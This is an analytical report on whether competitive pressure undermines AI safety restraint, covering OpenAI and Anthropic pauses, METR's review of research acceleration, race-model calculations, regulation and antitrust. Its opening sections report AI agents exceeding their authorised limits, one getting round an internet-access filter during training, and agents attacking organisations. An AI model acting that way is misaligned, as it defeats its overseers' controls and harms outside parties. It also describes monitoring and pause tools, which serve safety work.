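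Besides the pause in training, OpenAI stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could secure its systems, according to its president, Greg Brockman (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*). Fortune (2026) describes new monitoring tools that alert OpenAI's security staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar tool and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before the summer's incidents became public.

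OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got round a filter on its internet access. Late that month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its leading model. In internal tests, Astra had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do.

These decisions hurt the companies commercially. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself has said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Companies also earn nothing from customers on a model they don't release.

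However, a company that cared only about profit might have done much the same. If its agents attack other businesses, it may lose customers and face lawsuits or an official investigation. An agent that ignores its limits is also a worse product, which the company would eventually have to fix. Once a fault has caused visible damage, stopping to repair it may cost less than carrying on, so these pauses are better evidence about the second premise than the fourth.

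OpenAI's September pause in training may also have had a commercial benefit, since a pause can free machines for paying customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Nobody has shown that this influenced OpenAI's decision, but it would have made the pause cheaper.

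### Delays without an incident

A delay is better evidence that a norm influences a company if nothing has yet gone wrong, because the company then has fewer selfish reasons to stop. The closest example is Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, which it called too dangerous for the public in April 2026. Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company, quotes the post. It also notes that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos despite the restriction, on the day Anthropic announced the model.

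Anthropic began holding Mythos back in the same month that it dropped its pledge to pause. So a company can abandon a written promise because of competition and still accept a commercial loss for safety. Anthropic's leaders had the discretion to accept that loss, and customers and investors did not drive the company out of business for it. In November, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record.

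But the size of the sacrifice is uncertain, because only Anthropic knows how far ahead it was, and Amodei gave his estimate months after the event. A powerful hacking tool could also have harmed Anthropic's own customers, so caution was again partly in the company's interest.

Amodei set out his general position in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and that democratic governments and the industry jointly manage the pace of development. He also wanted the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to letting in such evaluators without waiting for anyone else to do so.

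In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He repeats his points about authoritarian states and lost benefits, and says he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but he names no evidence that would convince it. Zvi asks why we should expect Anthropic to notice that it had reached that point, and then to act on it.

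In the second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model better from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. He wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

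Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Anthropic's staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the pause on releases would last until Anthropic got better at detecting misuse, and that it had delayed some launches.

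Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security work in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of the most senior. This may slow the company more than the six weeks do, because the capability teams will still be without these people when pretraining starts.

The November delay followed a summer in which AI agents, some of them using Anthropic's own models, had attacked several organisations. No single incident forced the delay, but the attacks had made it easier to justify to employees and shareholders.

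### How much a 14-day wait slows down

After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work during that time. The wait is meant to give people time to study the model before the company uses it to build others, and so to slow recursive self-improvement.

Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may get longer. Global News points out that it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require of every frontier developer.

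The effect of delaying a new model's use in capability research depends on how often new models arrive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, which is roughly one every month or two. If each advanced the frontier, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research for a quarter to half of the time before its successor was ready. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the successor would usually finish training first, so researchers would nearly always be working with a model at least one generation old.

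The 14 days are a real but mild restriction. Researchers can keep using the previous model and prepare experiments to run on the new one on the fifteenth day.

### Reasons to discount the November delay

Tech Trenches argues that outsiders cannot independently check Anthropic's promise. Nobody outside the company saw the original date in November or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when security is good enough. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because Anthropic draws the line between safety research and capability research and has not announced that anyone will check the records.

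Anthropic had already told investors, in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it from theft. It listed this among the risks to the business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Five weeks later, and eleven days after its shares began trading, the company presented the delay to the public as an example of responsibility.

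Anthropic continued to sell new products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches concludes that a training run nobody can see was delayed, while the products that bring in money this quarter arrived on time.

The prospectus supports Anthropic more than this account suggests. Companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus, so it is better evidence of a real delay than an essay is. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved something. Anthropic also disclosed the delay just before it sold shares, when it had strong reason to look fast.

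A company that delays its next model can still sell the ones it has finished, but the loss comes later, when the delayed model reaches customers after a rival's. Pretraining was not due to start until January 2027, so nobody can measure that loss yet.

Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the second essay, according to WPXI. The rise is little evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because they had known about it since October. An index company was also adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. But if shareholders come to value caution, caution will cost companies less than the second premise assumes.

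Amodei's general reply to such doubts is that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Zvi, however, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

Outside evaluators could settle some of these disputes, and Anthropic had begun working with them by November. But Zvi writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Competition has weakened this promise too, though the companies have partly kept it.

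### How fast Anthropic was improving its models

The evidence most awkward for Anthropic comes from a review it invited. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, studied the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear goals and results that are easy to check.

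METR's main measurement of how fast Anthropic is improving its models uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR thinks the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3.

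METR acknowledges that the comparison may exaggerate the change if Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow. The company may also have improved less on messy tasks that are hard to score. But METR may have underestimated the change, because some growth rates had risen again shortly before the review ended.

METR's staff guess that AI's help to researchers accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. They are confident that faster growth in computing power for training is not the cause. They saw no clear obstacle that would stop progress over the next twelve months, though they might have missed one. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for.

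A small delay would slow Anthropic, but at this speed the company would still progress much faster than it did a year before. If it now makes two weeks' worth of its earlier progress every week, it could stop all work for six weeks of the year and still make 92 weeks' worth in the remaining 46. The November delay affects only pretraining, so it reduces progress by even less.

METR's findings are consistent with a real delay. The review ended before the pretraining delay could have had much effect, and most of the acceleration happened before Amodei's first essay. A company can speed up because its tools have improved and still choose not to go as fast as those tools allow. But Anthropic wasn't slowing down in absolute terms, though people who heard the call to slow down might have assumed it was.

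The review also shows how much outsiders miss when they have only a company's public statements. In August Anthropic had written in a published risk report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

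Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Constantin reports that by late November Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for a dramatic speed-up.

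Even the review's readers have to take much of it on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

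Both reasons come from competition, but the second is also a safety argument. If Anthropic published what had doubled its speed, rivals could copy it and the whole race would speed up. The public therefore can't easily judge whether a particular redaction protected people or profits. METR saw the full evidence and could have judged better. A government agency with the same access could too, and it wouldn't need Anthropic's permission to publish.

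### What rivals did

Amodei's September essay quickly won support. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". The Indian Express also counts Google DeepMind among the supporters. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed with Amodei's call.

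Before the essay appeared, Altman had told his staff that he was open to a pause coordinated with other companies, Siddiqui reports. He later went further in a public statement quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and that companies should not wait for new laws or exemptions from competition law before acting. He also said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that a piece of work is safe enough, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

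Google's products show less sign of a slowdown. It released four versions of its new Gemini 4 model between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Anthropic's proposals. Constantin reports that on 29 November, a day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities. Meta released a new open-weight model in August, about a week before OpenAI announced its first pause.

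These releases fit the third premise, because they show that Anthropic and OpenAI did not slow the whole industry and that customers who wanted something new in those weeks could find it elsewhere. They don't prove that Google or Meta cut corners, since a company can test a model thoroughly and still release it quickly.

The less burdensome safety measures spread fastest. Within days of Anthropic promising to admit evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise, and the White House later encouraged the rest of the industry to take similar steps. Admitting evaluators takes some staff time and means giving up some secrecy, whereas a company that delays pretraining can lose its lead. OpenAI's pauses had separate causes, so they are not evidence that it was following Anthropic.

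On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anews explains that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. One suggested measure of a model's capability is perplexity, which reflects how well it predicts the next piece of text.

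OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and it asked the other leading developers to commit to the same. Tech Trenches notes that the proposal contains no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. The promise would also restrict OpenAI only after the company decided that human control was in danger.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. Three and a half years later, OpenAI was still proposing limits and the leading models had become far more capable, so a shared belief that limits would be good had not been enough to produce them.

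The restraint of 2026 counts against the strongest form of the fourth premise, that no norm ever changes what a company does under competition. Anthropic gave up part of a lead with Mythos when no rival had promised to do the same, and it delayed a training run although its nearest competitors were at most a few months away. But most of the delays lasted weeks, and the longest known one lasted about four months, which is less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks the world could use.

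Neither company claims it can close that gap alone. OpenAI cites what it lost by pausing in September as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without falling behind competitors. Amodei, who wants Congress to set binding rules, writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

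## Whether law and agreements can change what competition rewards

Common rules are the strongest answer to the idea that competition defeats every attempt at restraint, because caution puts a company behind only if its rivals can be less careful. Companies that must all meet the same standard can still compete on everything else.

In the early nineteenth century, many London bakers whitened cheap bread with alum, so a baker who refused had to charge more or sell a greyer loaf. In the 1870s Parliament strengthened the law against adulterated food and had public analysts test food, and the use of alum declined. Bakers still competed on price, but honest ones no longer had to compete with bakers who used alum.

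### A legal minimum in the race model

Armstrong and colleagues left law out of their race model, so this report's figures come from adding a legal minimum safety level to the earlier example of two teams with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. Without a law, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

Suppose a law requires both teams to have a safety level of at least 0.8. The chance of disaster is then at most 20 per cent, whoever wins. The leader can also nearly remove the danger by raising its safety level almost to 1. It would still win, because the trailing team could overtake it only by going below the legal minimum.

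If the law binds only the leader, the trailing team wins with a safety level just under 0.6, because the leader can't lower its own in response. The chance of disaster still falls to about 40 per cent, because the trailing team doesn't have to cut safety as much to win.

| Who must reach 0.8 | Leader's safety level | Trailing team's safety level | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
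| Nobody | 0.4 | 0.2 | Leader | 60% |
| Both teams | 0.8 to almost 1 | 0.8 | Leader | 20% or less |
| Only the leader | 0.8 | Just under 0.6 | Trailing team | About 40% |

Both teams do better under a law that binds them both. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to at least 0.8, and the trailing team's rises from 0.2 to at least 0.4, although the trailing team still loses the race. A company that asks for such a law may therefore be sincere even if it doesn't expect to win. Under the one-sided law, the leader's payoff drops to 0.3, so the leader has good reason to oppose that law.

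In this model, the leader cuts its safety level only to stop the trailing team from overtaking it. A law that bound only the trailing team would therefore work as well as one that bound both, so a rule mainly needs to reach the developers who are behind.

The calculation assumes that a regulator can measure safety, that no third team is outside the law, and that the law changes neither the lead nor the enmity. It also assumes that both teams obey. If the leader takes every precaution, the trailing team expects a payoff of 0.5 by obeying and nearly 0.8 by cheating. The expected penalty for cheating must therefore be at least 0.3, almost a third of what a safe victory is worth. If regulators catch only half of all cheats, the penalty for those caught must be twice as large.

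### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a minimum standard. It applies to any company that offers general-purpose models in Europe, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. However, the EU's code of practice leaves developers to propose their own criteria for acceptable risk, so it falls short of a fixed minimum.

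New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. Illinois has an audit law, SB 315. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists both, along with California's SB 53, among the transparency laws that Anthropic supported. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary.

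| Instrument | Whom it binds | Penalty | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers offering general-purpose models in Europe | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also order a model off the market | The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | None possible before the law takes effect in January 2027 |
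| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | None | Nothing to enforce |
| Amodei's five principles | All frontier developers, if Congress agrees | The government could block unsafe models | A proposal only |

A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns $3 million in about half an hour, so New York's fines alone would not deter it from skipping a test that takes two months. The largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. That might still be worth paying to win the race, but losing the European market would cost the company far more.

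Disclosure laws also don't require any particular level of safety, and larger fines would not change that. A developer with a safety level of 0.4 can comply by accurately describing its poor precautions. Publicity may shame a careless developer into improving, or reassure rivals that a developer is careful, but the law requires neither to happen. Companies can also write documents mainly to satisfy the law. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and he worries that less willing companies could easily game a required risk report.

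### Amodei's proposal for Congress

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that it is time to go beyond transparency. He wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those four grounds, so that officials couldn't use the power to reward political friends.

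His November essay extends this into five principles, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. Companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop better ones.
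5. Companies meet set safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

The waiting period acts most directly on competition. An agency could extend it considerably, according to the essay quoted in Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, while Anthropic has committed itself to only 14 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Amodei may have other reasons for starting small, but we would expect this difference if competitive pressure limits how long a company can wait alone and a common rule would relieve much of that pressure.

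The third principle would help regulators detect cheating, which is otherwise hard because companies use new models internally before anyone outside sees them. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

He also wants any federal law to mainly set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits just because they followed that law. Zvi agrees with both points. Lawsuits add a penalty that grows with the harm, though they can't deter a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to pay.

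Some critics find the proposal too weak. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks its waiting periods are too short and that nothing in it would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that regulating models one by one can't work, because nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This challenges the race model's assumption that regulators can measure safety. If an agency certifies a model's safety at 0.8 and its true safety level is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent instead of 20, and the certificate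 may discourage further checks.

### What made flying safer

Amodei compares AI to cars, drugs and aeroplanes, and models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether an aircraft design is safe enough to fly passengers in the United States. Aviation is a useful test because airlines and manufacturers compete hard and caution costs them money.

Leaders of the early American aviation industry asked for federal safety standards because they thought flying could not become a large business without them. Congress passed the first ones in 1926. In 1978 Congress stopped controlling fares and routes but kept the safety rules. Competition became much fiercer, and several famous airlines went bankrupt.

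Flying nevertheless kept getting safer. Airline safety researchers Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Better engines, navigation and weather forecasts account for part of this, but the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong competition must lower safety.

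Several arrangements helped. Manufacturers can't sell an airliner to American carriers until the FAA approves its design, so a rival gains little by skipping the tests. Independent investigators publish the causes of accidents, so every airline can learn from them. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report dangerous mistakes confidentially, usually without punishment for honest errors.

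The rules also affect foreign competitors. Since 1992 the FAA has checked whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't add flights to the United States. Weak supervision at home therefore makes it harder for an airline to compete for American passengers.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how competition can lead a company to get around even strong rules. Boeing launched the aircraft in 2011 to catch up with a more efficient Airbus, and it wanted to spare airlines the cost of training their pilots in simulators. It downplayed a new system that could push the nose down, and the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Regulators grounded the aircraft around the world only after two crashes had killed 346 people and revealed the fault. The grounding, which lasted 20 months in the United States, cost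 Boeing billions of dollars.

AI is harder to regulate than aviation in three ways. Engineers understand well why wings break, but nobody can yet reliably predict what a new AI model will do. Developers replace their models every few months, while airliner designs stay in service for decades. An AI model can also attack other companies' computers during testing, whereas an aircraft is harmless to the public until it flies.

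The greatest difference between aviation and AI is in how regulators learn. Aviation became safe partly through thousands of accidents, and after each one the industry could still correct its mistakes. If the worst AI accident is a global catastrophe, nobody will be able to learn from it. Amodei accepts that the comparison may soon fail, writing that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes and would then need stricter rules.

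### Rivals abroad

An American law would not bind a developer in Beijing that sells nothing in the United States. This resembles the one-sided case in the race model, where the law makes the leader lose. But in the model, the trailing team can overtake at once. Chinese developers were about six months behind in 2026, so American developers would lose their lead only if a rule delayed them by more than that.

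Suppose a waiting period delayed American developers by three months with each generation of models while Chinese developers kept their pace. A seven-month lead would survive two generations and disappear with the third. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because companies could use their older models for research during the wait. Still, a single delay is much easier to defend than a permanent rule, unless China adopts one too.

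One reply is to lengthen democracies' lead over China. Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Amodei supports three bills on chip exports, and lawmakers wanted to add provisions from all three, among others, to the year-end defence bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

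In the race model, doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level to 0.8 without any agreement. But if the attempt to hold China back also doubles enmity from 0.5 to 1, the safety level returns to 0.4 and the chance of disaster to 60 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that *China Daily*, a state newspaper, has already objected to Amodei's plan as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

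The other reply is an agreement with China. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected that when Trump and Xi met again in November, in Shenzhen, the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

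A reporting channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, a runaway American AI agent broke into a Chinese power network and Beijing thought Washington had ordered an attack. The channel's usefulness largely depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the call, as an investor told AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But neither the channel nor the exchange of testing methods limits how fast anyone builds AI, so they don't change how much competition rewards speed.

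Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump had more room to approve the talks because he was confident in the American lead. This suggests the talks could become harder if China catches up, even though they would matter most then.

Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, has proposed a broader agreement under which both countries would stop training and releasing new models until they can ensure that people stay in control, WKAR reports. Such a freeze would change the reward for speed but would be much harder to verify than a telephone line.

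### Whether rules protect the largest companies

Smaller companies object that a slowdown would keep the leaders in front. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models told NPR that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model that day would dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, said that locked-out rivals could only sell themselves to the leader or close. The search company Perplexity thinks people should be sceptical of any company that asks for regulation to protect its own position. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire accuses Anthropic of asking for such regulation.

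The objection is strong against a complete freeze, because a company six months behind would stay six months behind. It is weaker against Amodei's waiting period, which restricts the use of significantly more capable models. A trailing company with an ordinary model could continue at full speed and narrow the gap.

Legislators can also spare small companies the cost of compliance. California's SB 53 exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million, which Amodei says Anthropic supported to protect start-ups. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, a scale few companies can afford. But a revenue threshold could also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, so a threshold based on the model's capabilities would be safer if regulators could measure them well.

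Strict rules would probably still favour large companies to some extent, because a company with billions in revenue can more easily afford an audit. In most versions of the race model, having fewer teams makes the race safer, so some concentration may reduce the risk of disaster. But that is a poor reason to welcome concentration, since a few companies with little competition could charge high prices and gain political power. The Delphi panel rated the concentration of power almost as severe a risk as racing.

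### When cooperation is illegal

A norm among competitors can break the law even if its purpose is safety. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They accused the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

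The alleged agreement took place largely in public. According to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the complaint cites responses from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who all agreed with Amodei's essay the day it appeared. It also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The employees had asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

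According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own or ask Congress or the White House for regulation. They object to rivals agreeing to slow down together. But if a company that slows down alone loses customers to the others, it has less reason to slow down alone than as part of an agreement.

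The plaintiffs would have to prove that there was an agreement, and public praise for an essay may not amount to one. If they do, good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethical code that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that only Congress could make an exception.

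An agreement between companies on how to test models is much easier to defend legally than an agreement to limit how capable the models become. Amodei has asked the government to mediate talks on such agreements or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Altman thinks the companies can begin talking without a waiver.

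Competition law therefore strengthens the case for binding rules. A law could impose the waiting period that the companies may not be allowed to arrange themselves, and elected legislators would decide its length instead of four companies that stand to profit from it.

### Why legislators may refuse

Governments may refuse to make binding rules because they fear that a rival will overtake them, which is also why companies refuse to slow down. When Trump agreed to the alert system with Xi, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

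His administration has also tried to stop American states from making their own rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while Musk's company and the Justice Department were suing over the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

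The companies influence legislators too. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI likes much of Amodei's essay but says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar imbalance in OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, which covers the overriding of state laws in far more detail than how anyone would measure danger or who would assess it.

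Companies have a legitimate interest in uniform rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that conflicting state laws are especially expensive for small businesses. But a national law that cancels strong state rules and puts little in their place would lower the standards companies must meet. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, objected to a proposed three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

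Fear of falling behind has not always determined AI policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In the November 2026 elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

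The FRONTIER Act has also become stricter. Its original text would have barred states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, proposed in November that stronger state laws remain in force. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement. Trahan's Republican co-sponsor had not yet agreed to the changes.

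The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both houses. Trump, who has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", will be president until January 2029, so a binding federal rule before then will probably need either his consent or many Republican votes.

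## What ethics teaching does to computing students

Where no binding rule exists, how carefully a company builds AI depends partly on its engineers. Most of them studied computing, and many computing degrees now include some ethics. Supporters of this teaching hope it will change what students believe or value, and so change the decisions they later make at work. Researchers know much more about its effect on beliefs and values than on decisions, because surveying students after class is easier than following graduates into their jobs.

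### Ethics inside technical courses

Many universities teach computer ethics as a separate course. Critics think this gives students the impression that ethics isn't really part of their subject. An embedded module instead takes up one or two sessions of a technical course and deals with a moral problem that arises from the material.

Harvard University added ethics modules to 14 computing courses between spring 2017 and spring 2018. A philosopher, usually a doctoral student, designed each module with the course's lecturer and taught it. Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Embedded EthiCS*, explain that even students who cared about ethics soon lost sight of it when they had a technical problem to solve. They hoped that meeting moral questions in one course after another would make thinking about them a habit.

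In the machine learning course, the philosopher described an employer whose hiring method had a sound business reason but gave results that correlated with applicants' race. The students discussed whether this was discrimination. On one theory, an employer discriminates by treating people differently because of their race. On another, it discriminates by keeping a disadvantaged group down, even if it never considers race. This employer could be guilty of discrimination on the second theory but not the first.

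The class then used the two theories to discuss COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. Students also discussed a mathematical proof that several reasonable definitions of fairness usually can't all be satisfied at once. For homework, they designed a hiring algorithm that would do less harm to disadvantaged groups, and defended their choices.

Such a class gives students practice in noticing a moral problem and arguing about it, though the philosopher had already found the problem for them. An engineer at work has to notice problems herself, often under deadline pressure that the students didn't face.

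The method has spread well beyond Harvard. In one academic year, the University of Toronto counted more than 8,000 enrolments in computing courses with ethics modules.

### Interest, attitudes and confidence

In every Harvard course with published results, at least 80 per cent of the students who answered the survey found the ethics module interesting. Fewer said it helped them think more clearly about the moral issues, with shares ranging from 60 per cent in the introduction to AI to 100 per cent in a course on data systems.

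These answers show that computing students will tolerate ethics teaching and even ask for more of it, which some lecturers had doubted. They don't establish whether the students' values changed, because Grosz and colleagues surveyed students only after the class and had no comparison group of students who hadn't taken it. Grosz and colleagues wanted to measure the effect over several years, including after graduation, but had not yet found a way to do so.

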